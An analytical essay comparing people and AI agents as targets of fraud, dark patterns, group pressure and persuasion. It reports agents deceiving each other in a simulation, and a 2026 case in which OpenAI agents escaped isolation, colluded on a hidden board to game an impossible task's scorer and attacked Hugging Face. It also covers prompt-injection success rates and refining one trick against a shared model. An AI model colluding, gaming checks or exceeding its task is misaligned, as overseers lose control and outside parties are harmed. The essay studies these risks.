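Most fraud victims never report it. The FTC estimates that fraud may have cost consumers as much as $195.9 billion in 2024, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Americans lost a record $15.9 billion to scams in 2025, FTC says*. That upper estimate depends on how few victims come forward, and *Five Fraud Stats From 2025* cites law enforcement's guess that between 2% and 6.7% do. Consumer Federation of America's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026) starts from the FBI's data and estimates losses of $148.2 billion for 2025, up 25.8% from the year before. That implies about $118 billion for 2024,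 $78 billion less than the FTC's upper estimate. The federation counts only online crime, which may explain some of the difference, but both figures are mostly guesses about unreported losses.

Even an exact total would not give an error rate, because nobody knows how many times swindlers tried. The 38% is not an error rate either. People who just delete a scam message rarely report it, so the reports probably overrepresent people who lost money.

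### Phishing trials on staff

To measure how often people fall for a trick, you have to send it to a known number of people. Many companies do this with phishing emails, which pose as legitimate messages to get people to click a link or reveal a password. The companies send fake ones to their own staff and show a page of advice to anyone who clicks.

Ho, Mirian and colleagues, in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, analysed eight months of simulated phishing emails sent in 2023 to 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health, a large Californian hospital system. Each employee received one fake email a month, drawn from a set of ten. The hospital randomly assigned the employees to five groups. Four groups saw different kinds of training when they clicked, and the fifth saw an error message that didn't mention phishing.

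The choice of email affected click rates far more than the training did. The least successful email fooled 1.8% of recipients and the most successful 30.8%. Even among emails about staff benefits, one fooled 7.6% and another 30.8%. Training lowered the odds of clicking by 9.5% (95% confidence interval roughly 5% to 14%) and the average click rate by 1.7 percentage points. If 130 out of 1,000 untrained employees would click on an email, training of this kind would reduce that to about 113, which makes little difference to an attacker who needs only one password.

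One reason is that few people read the advice. More than half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds, and staff completed only 24% of them. Those who completed an interactive session had 19% lower odds of clicking afterwards than those who didn't. They may have been more careful people to begin with. But completing a plain page of advice had no such benefit, which suggests that the interactive exercise helped. Ho and colleagues also found no sign that employees who had recently taken the hospital's compulsory annual security course clicked less often.

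Training did worse in an earlier trial, *Phishing in Organizations* (2021), in which Lain and colleagues followed about 14,000 company employees for 15 months and offered training to half of them. In the group offered training, 801 employees clicked on at least two phishing emails, compared with 647 in the other group. The follow-up, *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024), found that training had a small benefit, but worked no better than emails that warned staff of the consequences of failing again. Interviews suggested that training could also leave employees overconfident.

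Clicking a link is only the first step towards a loss. The hospital had also set its filters to let the fake emails through, so these rates measure how often people click once an email has got past technical defences.

### Who falls for fraud

In the first month, 9.7% of the hospital's employees clicked. After eight months, 56% had clicked at least once. If all employees had been equally likely to click on any given email, about 65% would have clicked at least once by then, and fewer than 1% would have clicked four or more times. In fact, 3.5% clicked four or more times. So the hospital had some habitual clickers, but finding and retraining them would not have solved its problem, because most people who clicked did so only once. They included doctors, nurses, accountants and IT staff.

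This is evidence against the belief that victims are mainly old or unintelligent. Americans over 60 reported $7.7 billion of the losses in the FBI's figures for 2025, or about 37%. Most of the losses were reported by people who were younger or didn't give their age. Dollar figures also exaggerate how gullible older people are, because older people tend to have more savings to lose. In the FTC's recent annual data, people in their twenties who reported a fraud were more likely to have lost money than those in their seventies, though the older victims typically lost more.

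Knowledge of the subject doesn't reliably protect people either. A 2006 study for the NASD Investor Education Foundation found that victims of investment fraud scored higher on a test of financial knowledge than non-victims. Investment swindlers look for people who have money and are interested in investing it, which helps explain the result. Investment scams accounted for about half of the losses reported to the FTC in 2025, according to PYMNTS's *Consumer Fraud Losses Quintupled Since 2020, FTC Says*.

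The ten hospital emails suggest that whether someone falls for a trick depends heavily on how well it fits their circumstances that day. A person who would never believe an email about a foreign lottery may well click on one about their own holiday allowance.

### Agents that trade and keep shop

In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues at Microsoft (2025) built a simulated market where AI agents buy meals or hire contractors for imaginary customers, and other agents represent the sellers. The researchers let some sellers lie in their descriptions, for example about credentials or reviews, and let others use prompt injection. They measured the average payments that went to the dishonest seller, out of a possible 3.0.

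The dishonest seller typically received less than 1.0 when the buyers were GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected by anything the researchers tried, while one form of prompt injection raised Gemini's payments to 1.6. Prompt injection often led the older GPT-4o and two small open models to send every payment to the dishonest seller, and ordinary false claims also worked on the small models.

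The same experiments revealed a weakness that a seller could exploit without lying. Every model chose the first offer it received between 60% and 100% of the time, and almost never chose the third. Sonnet 4.5, which resisted lies best, was one of two models that accepted the first offer every time in some conditions. A buyer loses nothing by taking the first of several equal offers, but an agent that never waits for the others can't know whether they are equal.

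In 2025, Anthropic began using an agent named Claudius, based on its Claude models, to sell snacks and novelties to staff in its San Francisco office, with help from Andon Labs. The first version lost money, and Anthropic concluded that it would not hire Claudius. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase with newer models and better tools, in which loss-making weeks largely disappeared. Claudius became much better at dealing with honest customers, but staff could still fool it. One employee convinced it, without any evidence, that a whole department had voted for a particular name for the shop's new manager. Andon Labs and Anthropic also put a vending machine in the Wall Street Journal's newsroom, where people quickly manipulated the agent, according to Vending Times' *Andon launches AI-run store in San Francisco* (2026).

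None of this gives a success rate, because nobody counted the failed attempts. Anthropic's employees were also unusually keen to trick the AI shopkeeper and knew a lot about how it worked. A human shopkeeper with several hundred playful customers might also have given away a few things.

Andon Labs has since moved on to whole stores and cafes, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine*. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes another Andon Labs project, a simulated year of business that includes hostile suppliers. Agents are scored mainly on how well they run the business, so a good score means that a model survived its suppliers' tricks, but doesn't reveal how often it fell for them. *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation*, a short trade report, describes another simulation, in which the agents deceived each other.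 GPT-5.6 Sol persuaded its rivals to agree on a minimum price and then undercut them, and Claude Opus 5 made the largest profit after breaking 11 agreements. Recent models can evidently still be deceived by a competitor's promise, at least in a simulation.

People may not notice when their AI agent gets them a bad deal. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), agents bought and sold the real belongings of 69 employees. In the version that counted, they made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. In other versions, Anthropic secretly gave some people the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 and others the stronger Opus 4.5. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, when the median price was $12. Yet people rated the deals as almost equally fair, at 4.05 for Opus and 4.06 for Haiku on a scale of 1 to 7. Nobody was trying to cheat, but people who don't notice a bad deal may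 also not notice when their agent has been defrauded.

### Scam websites and deceptive designs

*ScamWorld* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides the best measurements of how agents respond to fraud aimed at people. The researchers rebuilt 363 scam websites, in 26 languages, that victims and authorities had reported, and sent agents to them with ordinary requests such as booking a rental. They counted an agent as deceived if it made the payment or handed over the information that the site was built to obtain. Every site displayed some sign of the fraud before that point, but the researchers had to add the sign themselves on about half of the sites.

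The six models, all from 2026, were deceived on between 11% (OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna) and 35% (DeepSeek V4.1 Flash) of the sites. On 53 legitimate sites, they completed between 94% and 100% of tasks. They were more likely to make payments than to reveal passwords or cryptocurrency wallet details. Four of the six are their makers' lighter models, called Flash or Haiku, so the most capable models might do better.

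When the researchers instead asked whether a site was legitimate or a scam, the same models recognised 88% to 100% of the scams. In Firestone's terms, they largely had the competence to detect scams but failed in performance. Some agents noted that a site looked suspicious and then carried on, at times treating the user's original request as permission to accept whatever terms the site had added. A one-sentence warning made agents harder to deceive, but also reduced the number of tasks they completed on legitimate sites.

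People show a similar gap. Training helps laboratory volunteers spot phishing emails, but the benefit mostly disappears at work, where people are busy with something else. Being busy with another task is therefore as good an excuse for an agent as for a nurse, though the money is lost in either case.

No published study appears to have tested people and AI agents on the same fraud. The closest research is on dark patterns, website designs that push visitors into choices they didn't intend, such as a preselected expensive delivery option. Dark patterns are usually less serious than fraud, and sometimes legal. In *DECEPTICON*, Cuvin, Zhu and Yang (2025) tested people and six agents on 600 artificial tasks and 100 taken from real websites. The table gives the share of attempts in which the dark pattern succeeded.

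| Design | People | Agents, lowest to highest |
|---|---|---|
| Adds costs or items quietly | 54.5% | 50.0–86.2% |
| Creates time pressure | 22.7% | 50.0–87.5% |
| Draws attention to the wrong option | 23.3% | 47.4–65.6% |
| Claims that other people approve | 17.7% | 60.0–94.1% |
| Puts obstacles in the way | 44.0% | 85.7–100% |
| Demands an unnecessary step | 33.8% | 45.5–72.2% |
| All artificial tasks | 31.0% | 59.6–78.5% |
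| Tasks from real websites | 33.4% | 55.0–71.4% |

People did best against claims that others approve, which most of the agents nearly always accepted. They did worst at noticing quiet additions, and the best agent did slightly better than they did. Cuvin and colleagues report that larger models and models that reason for longer are easier to steer. But newer models were not always more susceptible. In the main results, GPT-5 fell for the artificial designs 70.8% of the time, compared with 78.5% for the older GPT-4o.

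*SusBench* (2025) reports a similar comparison of 29 people and five agents, but with a different result. Overall, the two groups avoided the designs at comparable, though not identical, rates.

The studies may disagree partly because they tested different designs. The gap between people and agents would be small in a test made up mostly of quiet additions and large in one made up of popularity claims. But 45 of the 100 real-website tasks in *DECEPTICON* involved quiet additions, and the gap was still at least 20 points. The studies also used different agents and browser-connection software, and *DECEPTICON* found that such software can matter. On this evidence, agents from 2025 were somewhere between as easy to mislead as people and about twice as easy.

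### Five attempts and five hundred

All these rates describe a single attempt, or a handful. If a trick succeeds with probability $p$ each time, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

If a trick works 1% of the time, the probability that it works at least once is 4.9% in 5 attempts ($1-0.99^5$) and 99.3% in 500 attempts ($1-0.99^{500}$). The probability passes 50% at the 69th attempt.

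The formula can be badly wrong because real attempts are not independent. Suppose a trick works 1% of the time because one target in a hundred always falls for it and the others never do. Trying it 500 times on the same target still has only a 1% chance of working. Results for hospital staff were closer to the independent case. The formula predicts that about 65% would be fooled at least once, and 56% were.

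Models lie somewhere in between too. In November 2025, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5, the document that reports its safety tests, gave results for a set of especially strong prompt injections from the security company Gray Swan. A single attempt succeeded 4.7% of the time. At least one of ten attempts succeeded 33.6% of the time, and at least one of a hundred 63.0% of the time. If the attempts had been independent, the last two figures would have been 38.2% and 99.2%. So some of the tasks in the test resisted far more attempts than the formula would predict. A user who saw only the first figure would still have had a much too favourable idea of how the model would stand up to a persistent attacker. (Anthropic has replaced this model several times since.)

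A scammer can rarely try 500 tricks on one person, because after the first few most people grow suspicious, block the sender or tell somebody. Scammers instead send one message each to 500 people. This makes a company with 500 employees much easier to break into than any one of them is to fool, because a scammer can make 500 attempts in a morning and may need only one employee to click.

An attacker can try 500 times to deceive an agent if it starts each conversation with no memory of the earlier ones. The agent's operator could keep a record across conversations and block anyone who keeps trying, which would give the agent some of the protection that suspicion gives a person. But an attacker can practise out of the operator's sight, as with KataGo, on a downloaded copy or through their own account with the same model.

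An even bigger difference is that a trick that fools one AI agent may also fool many others built on the same model. Suppose a swindler sends a trick with a 1% success rate to 100,000 people, once each. About 1,000 of them fall for it, and the swindler learns little that would help with the other 99,000. If those 100,000 people instead use agents built on one model, the swindler can privately try 500 versions of a trick, find that about five work, which is the same 1% success rate, and send the best one to everybody. Owners give their agents different instructions, and a model doesn't always respond to the same text in the same way, so perhaps the trick works on only half of them, which still leaves 50,000 victims.

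People fall for scams too, and that is a reasonable reply for a single encounter with a dishonest website, since the best agents don't clearly fall for scams more often than people do. It doesn't address the 50,000, because people's mistakes are less strongly correlated than agents'.

### Defences on each side

The same uniformity helps the defender. A developer who learns of a working trick can change the model or its filters for all 100,000 users at once, whereas the hospital had to train its employees one by one and gained 1.7 percentage points. A patch's usefulness depends on how far it generalises. Repairs to KataGo did not stop slightly different attacks, and blocking one wording of a trick may not stop another.

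Colleagues protect people because they see the situation differently, or at least from outside. Anthropic added an AI manager to protect Claudius, its AI shopkeeper, in the same way, but built both on the same model. The manager approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them, and Anthropic observed that the manager shared many of Claudius's blind spots. Human colleagues did better. When both agents were about to agree to a contract for the future delivery of onions, an employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts, and they cancelled it.

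Fixed procedures also helped. Claudius had to look up prices and delivery times before quoting them, could collect payment before ordering, and could not make a purchase without checking with a person. These procedures work even if the agent believes a lie, because they limit what it can do as a result.

Banks provide a similar check for people, and it doesn't rely on the victim's judgement. A bank can delay a large transfer to an unfamiliar account whether a pensioner or an agent ordered it. The protection also depends on the payment method. In fraud reports to the FTC in 2025, people named credit cards most often, but bank payments accounted for the largest losses. Card payments are usually easier to reverse, but card limits also keep the amounts down, and the FTC's figures don't separate the two effects.

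A spending limit is the simplest of these checks to give an agent. If the agent needs a person's approval to spend more than $50, one successful trick costs the agent's owner at most that much, which many people would accept for the convenience. The swindler could still collect $2.5 million from the 50,000 victims in the example above. No single owner would have much reason to investigate, so the developer or the payment company would have to notice the pattern.

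## Cults, group pressure and the limits of human resistance

A swindler usually wants money, and the victim can still go home to family and friends. Cult leaders may ask for a follower's savings, job, marriage and children, and some followers give up all of them. If people have a weakness as serious as KataGo's trouble with rings of stones, cults are a likely place to find it. Cults can also put a person in a room full of people who all seem to agree, which a scam email can't do.

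### Who joined the Unification Church

The best numbers on recruitment come from the Unification Church, which Sun Myung Moon founded in Seoul in 1954. In the 1970s it attracted young, well-educated Americans and Europeans, who spent long hours raising money on the streets and married partners Moon had chosen for them. Barker (2018), in *The Unification Church*, describes how bewildered parents decided that only irresistible brainwashing could explain this behavior. Some paid "deprogrammers" to kidnap their adult children and hold them until they renounced the faith.

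Eileen Barker, a sociologist at the London School of Economics, tested the parents' theory by studying both people who joined and people who did not. In 1978 and 1979 she surveyed 224 British members, 217 people who attended workshops in the London area and 1,621 who applied to attend one, according to BRIN, a database of British religious statistics. She also observed workshops in person (The Spectator's review of her book, 1984).

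Of 1,000 people who agreed to attend an overnight Unification Church workshop in 1979, 90% had nothing more to do with the church. About 8% joined for longer than a week, and fewer than 4% were still members two years later. Barker (1986) concluded in *Religious Movements* that mind control could hardly be an adequate explanation for membership.

*Psychological induction into the large-group*, a separate study of the church's 21-day series of workshops, found a similar pattern. After the first two days, 71% of the participants left. The 9% who eventually joined the church were nearly a third of those who stayed, and they had weaker personal ties outside it than the people who dropped out later in the series.

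Whether these rates are low or high depends on what you compare them with. Some of Barker's critics found it remarkable that almost 4% of people were still members two years after a single overnight programme. They pointed out that only about 1% of the audience came forward at the rallies of the American evangelist Billy Graham, and those people then went back to their families and jobs. But Barker's 1,000 had already shown some interest by agreeing to come. According to a summary quoted in Wikipedia's article on *The Making of a Moonie*, fewer than one in 200 of all the people who ever visited one of the church's centres were members two years later. The church's recruiters also differed in skill. Barker's surveys covered Britain, while the recruiters at Boonville in California had a reputation for being unusually systematic and effective.

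### The dispute over brainwashing

Psychologists and psychiatrists who wrote about cults tended to describe membership as something done to a helpless victim, while most sociologists rejected this view. Barker's count rules out the parents' claim that nobody could resist or leave. But it doesn't show that the few who stayed had chosen freely, because coercion that fails on most people may still work on some.

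The evidence for brainwashing has a similar gap. Barker points out that supporters of the brainwashing theory relied mainly on former members, especially those who had been deprogrammed. Former members who left on their own were considerably less hostile to the movements. People whose parents had paid to have them kidnapped and deprogrammed also had good reasons to agree that they had needed rescuing.

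Psychological tests that compared converts with the general population found little support for another theory, that cults attract unusually weak or pathetic people. Fraud victims, similarly, are not mainly old or unintelligent. Barker thinks that many converts were drawn to the church's religious teaching, a possibility that parents and psychiatrists tended to overlook. There were also fewer converts than people believed. Barker doubts that the church ever had more than a few thousand members in the West during the late 1970s and 1980s. Both sides exaggerated the numbers, the church to look successful and its opponents to make it look threatening.

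### Jonestown

In November 1978, members of the People's Temple, an American religious group that had moved to the jungle in Guyana, killed the US congressman Leo Ryan and four of his companions. A few hours later their leader, Jim Jones, and more than 900 of his followers were dead. In an act they had rehearsed several times, adults poisoned the babies first, then the older children, and then lined up to drink cyanide themselves.

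Nobody knows how many of them died willingly. Nearly 300 were under 17, and Barker cautions that some of the others may not have been entirely willing. But a large number of adults, including some who were reasonably well educated, apparently did what Jones told them. None of the tricks in the previous section led to anything this extreme, and a recruitment rate of 4% would not lead anyone to expect it.

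The anti-cult movement did not foresee the deaths at Jonestown. Its literature did not mention the People's Temple before 1978, but mentioned it constantly afterwards. Sociologists have since found that the group differed from most other new religions in important ways. In a January 1979 survey, pollsters asked Washington residents about several religious movements, including one the pollsters had made up. One in ten claimed to have heard of the invented movement, and more than a quarter disliked it. The public had learned to fear cults in general, but that fear is of limited use in recognizing which groups are dangerous.

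### When the flying saucers did not come

For nearly seventy years, the standard example of people clinging to a refuted belief was a small group around Dorothy Martin. In 1954 she predicted that a flood would destroy the world and that flying saucers would rescue her followers. The psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter joined the group under cover, along with observers they had hired. In *When Prophecy Fails* (1956) they wrote that after neither the flood nor the saucers came, the believers became more convinced and began looking for converts. They explained this by cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding conflicting beliefs. People may reduce that discomfort by finding new support for the belief they have sacrificed most for.

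Kelly (2025), in *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"*, argues that nearly the opposite happened. Martin recanted, the group broke up and its attempts to win converts stopped. Drawing on newly opened archives, the paper also reports that the group had been recruiting well before the prophecy failed, and that the three psychologists knew their central claims were false. According to Bunk, a site that collects writing on history, Festinger's papers at the University of Michigan became available in early 2025. They contain evidence that the researchers and their observers manipulated the group. Riecken, under the name Brother Henry, quickly rose to a high position in it.

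If Kelly is right, the believers reacted to the evidence much as sensible people would, only late. The theory of cognitive dissonance doesn't depend on this case, which had been its most vivid illustration, because psychologists have also tested it in many laboratory experiments. One reader of Kelly's article pointed out that Festinger and his colleagues may be a better example of their theory than Martin's followers were, since they made a bold prediction, saw it fail, and then campaigned successfully to win others over to it.

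### Asch and the three lines

In the 1950s the psychologist Solomon Asch showed groups of seven to nine students a line and asked which of three other lines had the same length. All but one were working for Asch, and in 12 of 18 rounds they gave the same wrong answer before the remaining student answered. People who did the task alone got it wrong less than 1% of the time. The 123 students who faced a unanimous majority gave the majority's wrong answer 36.8% of the time.

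In Solomon Asch's conformity experiments, students gave the right answer in nearly two-thirds of the rounds in which the rest of the group gave a wrong one, though textbooks often present the result as proof that people follow the crowd. About a quarter of the students never gave in. If every student had been equally likely to give in each time, only about 0.4% would have held out for all 12 rounds ($0.632^{12}$). The overall rate of giving in, 36.8%, is therefore an average of people who hardly ever conformed and people who nearly always did. Axel Franzen and Sebastian Mader repeated the experiment in Switzerland and reported in 2023 that people gave in 33% of the time, or 25% when they earned money for correct answers.

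Asch also varied the size of the majority. Students facing one opponent made almost no extra errors. With two opponents they answered wrongly 13.6% of the time, and with three, 31.8%. Adding more made little further difference. When one other person gave the right answer, students conformed only about a quarter as often. Organisers of Unification workshops seem to have understood that a single ally makes people less likely to conform. A former recruit at Barrytown in New York said newcomers could speak freely only to an assigned "buddy", who was always a long-standing member. The recruit and four others began meeting secretly in the early morning to share their doubts, and within days they were openly refusing to follow the rules.

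Giving in is not always a mistake. Suppose you think there is a 60% chance that the answer to a question is A rather than B, and then three people who are each right 70% of the time all say B. If their errors are independent, the odds in favour of B are

$$\frac{0.4}{0.6} \times \left(\frac{0.7}{0.3}\right)^3 \approx 8.5,$$

so B is now about 89% likely and you should change your mind. If the three always make the same errors, they count as one person, the odds are only about 1.6, and B is 61% likely. Asch's students had reason to trust the others, who presumably had normal eyesight and no motive to lie. Their mistake, if it was one, was to treat several actors following one script as independent witnesses.

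### Whether cults are adversarial examples for people

The computer engineer Wei Dai argued in *Two Neglected Problems in Human-AI Safety* (December 2018, in the collection *Human-AI Safety*) that people probably share a weakness with image classifiers, which fail on adversarial examples and in situations unlike the ones they learned from. Human brains also consist partly of learned components, which nobody designed with much foresight, and he saw no reason to expect human values to be exempt from such failures.

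Dai had once thought of people as having something like software bugs, which cause bad behaviour in rare cases. Comparing people with classifiers persuaded him that they may behave sensibly only in a small region of possible situations, with bad behaviour all around it. People could leave that region by gaining a great deal of power very quickly, encountering a much more addictive successor to video games, or hearing an argument that is wrong but extremely persuasive. Dai also thought that attackers have an advantage. A manipulator can easily check whether the target has accepted the new belief and keep adjusting the method until it works. A defender has to tell manipulation apart from useful information, and nobody has a good test for that.

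A researcher at UC Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI replied that people can also reason explicitly, and should often be able to notice when something is trying to mislead them. The researcher expected quick intuitive judgements about values to go badly wrong in unfamiliar surroundings, but noted that explicit reasoning has worked well in environments very different from the ones humans evolved in. Image classifiers, by contrast, fail on pictures almost identical to ones they handle correctly.

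Dai agreed that intuition and reasoning can check each other, and that people feel confused when the two disagree. But both can be wrong in the same direction, as when people reason their way to what they already want to believe. He thought this check might be enough to stop other people from exploiting us much of the time, with Nazism, conspiracy theories and cults as possible exceptions. He doubted it would hold against a much more powerful manipulator.

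Another researcher in the discussion accepted that some inputs make people behave badly, but thought the remedies would be quite different from those for machines. That seems right, since a developer can train a classifier on thousands of altered pictures, while a person can sleep on a decision or talk to a friend. A further commenter asked what it would mean for someone's values to be wrong. A religious conversion has no correct label, unlike a picture of an elephant. One possible standard is what converts think later. Most of the people in Barker's study who joined had left within two years, which suggests that many came to regard joining as a mistake, though some may have left for other reasons.

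A later objection was that cults use much stronger means than an adversarial example does. An altered picture is a single fixed, precisely calculated input. Cult recruiters respond to a newcomer's behavior, reward obedience, and control much of what the newcomer sees and hears for weeks or months. They also don't need precision, because ordinary members can learn the methods from simple spoken instructions.

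I find this objection convincing for pictures, and it fits the image experiments on people, in which faint alterations barely shifted their choices. KataGo's opponent is a closer parallel to a cult, because it responds to KataGo's moves over a whole game, but it wins with legal moves on an ordinary board. A cult that cuts people off from their friends is more like a Go player who keeps the opponent awake for a week before the match. People do have a weakness here, but an attacker has to do a great deal to exploit it.

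### Artificial persuaders

Dai's argument depends partly on what happens when a persuader better than any human tries to persuade people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested this in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three of its four experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI, typically for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. Nobody told them which they were talking to. The AI models included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4.

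The human persuaders included the best laypeople from a tournament with 1,154 entrants, as well as debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, spent about eight hours preparing and competed for a £1,000 prize. Afterwards, 43 of them returned for eight hours of coaching, in which they could practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. The table gives the average shift in opinion, compared with a chat about something unrelated.

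| Human persuaders | Shift (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Best laypeople from the tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

In a fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to the AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence, compared with 6.6 pence for talking to canvassers whose firm had raised money for the charity for years.

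The AI's advantage seems to have come from volume. Its messages averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while debaters took 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers restricted the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. Across the groups, the number of checkable factual claims in a conversation predicted persuasion very well, and better than the number of accurate claims did.

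Participants' sense that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how many of the partner's claims were inaccurate (a correlation of 0.05). This counts against the hope that explicit reasoning will protect people, though participants had little reason to check a stranger's claims during a short conversation in a paid online study.

On the other hand, humans and AIs are both more persuasive when they make more claims, and nobody found a hidden technique that overrides people's judgment. The effect also soon wears off. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, the AI's effect on those who replied had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. The AI's effect on donations had also disappeared.

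These experiments tested very good persuaders in single conversations, without the long control of someone's surroundings that makes cults effective. Hackenburg and colleagues don't know whether repeated conversations would sustain or strengthen the effect. Many people already talk to a chatbot every day, so repeated conversations would test Dai's fear more realistically than better arguments in a single one.

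### Conformity among language models

Language models also conform to majorities. In 2024 Xiaochen Zhu and colleagues adapted Asch's design by showing models the answers of several other supposed participants before asking for their own. All the models they tested moved towards the majority to some degree, whether or not it was right, and they moved further when they were initially less certain. Zhiyuan Weng, Guikun Chen and Wenguan Wang reported in 2025 that conformity among models working through reasoning problems in groups depended on the size of the majority and the length of the interaction. Both studies tested models that are now old.

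Models may resemble Asch's students only superficially. Many of the students who gave in told Asch afterwards that they knew the right answer but didn't want to stand out, and people conform less when they can write their answers privately. A model that answers a test question has no standing in the group to lose. It may treat the other answers as evidence, which is reasonable if they are independent. They often aren't, because developers tend to build teams of agents from copies of one model. Agreement among five copies may provide little more evidence than one copy's answer, as in the calculation above. The models that Avena and colleagues misled with another model's failed argument made this kind of mistake.

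### Seven hundred agents on a message board

The largest known case of AI agents joining in group misconduct took place in July 2026, when OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated the case with a member of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, and described it in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. One agent wrote in its reasoning, "We've found other agents!" About 700 later took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

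Most of the agents that looked for a way to cheat had a task that was unintentionally impossible, and they used the board to work out how to pass anyway. According to METR, they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, and less to steal answers. Greenblatt (2026), a summary of the inquiry by one of the investigators, also gives this as the most common motive. Agents recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was unethical and outside their task. They joined because they thought it would help the board's research into cheating, and because they were generally inclined to help their "peers".

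Some of the agents' behavior resembled that of a cult. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to get information for what they called the collective. Others looked for agents with little budget left and pressed them to volunteer. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack started, over 90% joined the attack. By comparison, 90% of the people at the workshops Barker studied went home and did not join.

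Those two figures are not comparable. The 533 agents had already spent hours working together on ways to cheat, so they are more like established members than visitors at a first workshop. Of the board's 1,200 participants, 58% joined the attack. Of all the agents OpenAI launched, at most a few per cent joined, but the great majority never took part in the board, so they can't be said to have resisted it. Some of the 500 or so participants that stayed out of the attack may also have finished running before it began.

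The comparison with human groups has other limits. A cult has to give newcomers a new purpose, whereas these agents had the same goal before they interacted. Most of them were also copies of a single internal OpenAI model; Greenblatt estimates that GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for about 5% of the activity. When 700 copies of one model with similar tasks make the same choice, it is closer to one decision repeated 700 times than to agreement among 700 people, who each have a different history and different reasons to refuse.

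Asch could measure group pressure because he knew how often people gave wrong answers when alone. METR had no such comparison, so its figures don't show how many of the agents would have attacked Hugging Face on their own. METR doubts that they could have achieved as much alone, but that doubt is about their ability rather than their willingness to attack. The investigators also had only six days at OpenAI, and they relied heavily on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, to read more than a thousand very long transcripts.

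At least one agent judged the activity malicious and refused to take part. *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning*, an online discussion of the inquiry, quotes its reasoning. A single dissenter in the room made Asch's students much less likely to conform, and friends and family outside may have had a similar effect on many of the people who left Barker's workshops. The agents on the board had almost nobody to talk to except copies of themselves with the same problem. A developer that wants a dissenter in a group of agents will probably have to put one there, and a different model with a different task would be a better choice than another copy.

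## Driving: which human driver is the yardstick

Human error is easier to measure in driving than with scams or cults, because nobody counts the scams people see through or the cult recruiters they turn away. US police file reports on nearly six million crashes a year, and highway agencies estimate how many miles people drive, which together give an error rate for human driving. Robotaxis, which carry passengers with nobody at the wheel, have now covered enough miles to have an error rate too. People still disagree about which human drivers to compare them with, because the average includes drivers who are drunk, texting or half asleep.

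### One fatal error in ten billion

Alyssa Vance, who had worked on AI for McDonald's drive-throughs, estimated how reliable human drivers are in *Humans are very reliable agents* (2022). The US has about one road death for every 100 million miles driven. If a driver makes 100 decisions a mile, that comes to one fatal error in 10 billion decisions:

$$\frac{1}{100{,}000{,}000 \times 100} = 10^{-10}.$$

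Vance wrote this as a reliability of 99.999999999%, which has one nine too many and should be 99.99999999%. The error hardly affects the argument, because Vance was comparing drivers with AI models that reached about 99.9% on handwritten digits, or 99.997% in a project that worked specifically on preventing rare failures. By the corrected figure, drivers were still about 300,000 times as reliable as the better of these. Vance thought self-driving cars had progressed much more slowly than other kinds of AI because researchers judged models by their average performance, while a car has to match people's worst-case reliability.

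The death rate is roughly right. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives 1.34 deaths per 100 million miles for 2022. At 100 decisions a mile, which Vance made clear is a guess, that would be one fatal error in 7.5 billion decisions.

Readers raised the more serious objection that drivers can correct most wrong decisions with another decision. Suppose a driver gets one decision in 1,000 wrong, or one every ten miles, and corrects all but one in 1,000 of these mistakes in time. Suppose also that only one in 100 of the uncorrected mistakes causes a crash, because lanes are wide and other drivers brake, and that one crash in 100 kills somebody. There would then be one fatal crash per 10 billion decisions, even though the driver was never more than 99.9% reliable at anything. The 99.9% accuracy of a program that labels digits measures something different, because the program gets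 one try at each picture, while a driver who sees something puzzling ahead can slow down and look again.

Some of the nines in human drivers' safety record come from engineering. In 2022 about 3.3 vehicles were in police-reported crashes for every million miles driven, so an average driver had one such crash in about 30 million of Vance's decisions. There were roughly 250 crashed vehicles for each death. Seat belts, airbags, crash barriers, ambulance crews and the low speed of many crashes help to explain why so few were fatal. One reader added that people have shaped everyday jobs around human mistakes over many years, so putting a machine into an unchanged job is likely to go wrong. Schneier and Sanders later made much the same point about safeguards. This explains where human reliability comes from, but a robotaxi still has to drive on the roads as they are.

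The readers also disagreed about whether the human average should include drunk drivers. One wanted to compare self-driving cars with a rested, attentive driver, since nobody wants a car that merely beats an average with drunks in it. Another replied that if robots replaced every driver, that average would be what mattered. A robotaxi should be compared with the average taxi driver, who is probably sober. But if robotaxis are cheaper than taxis, some new passengers will be people who would otherwise have driven home drunk or tired.

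### Waymo's crashes and the human baseline

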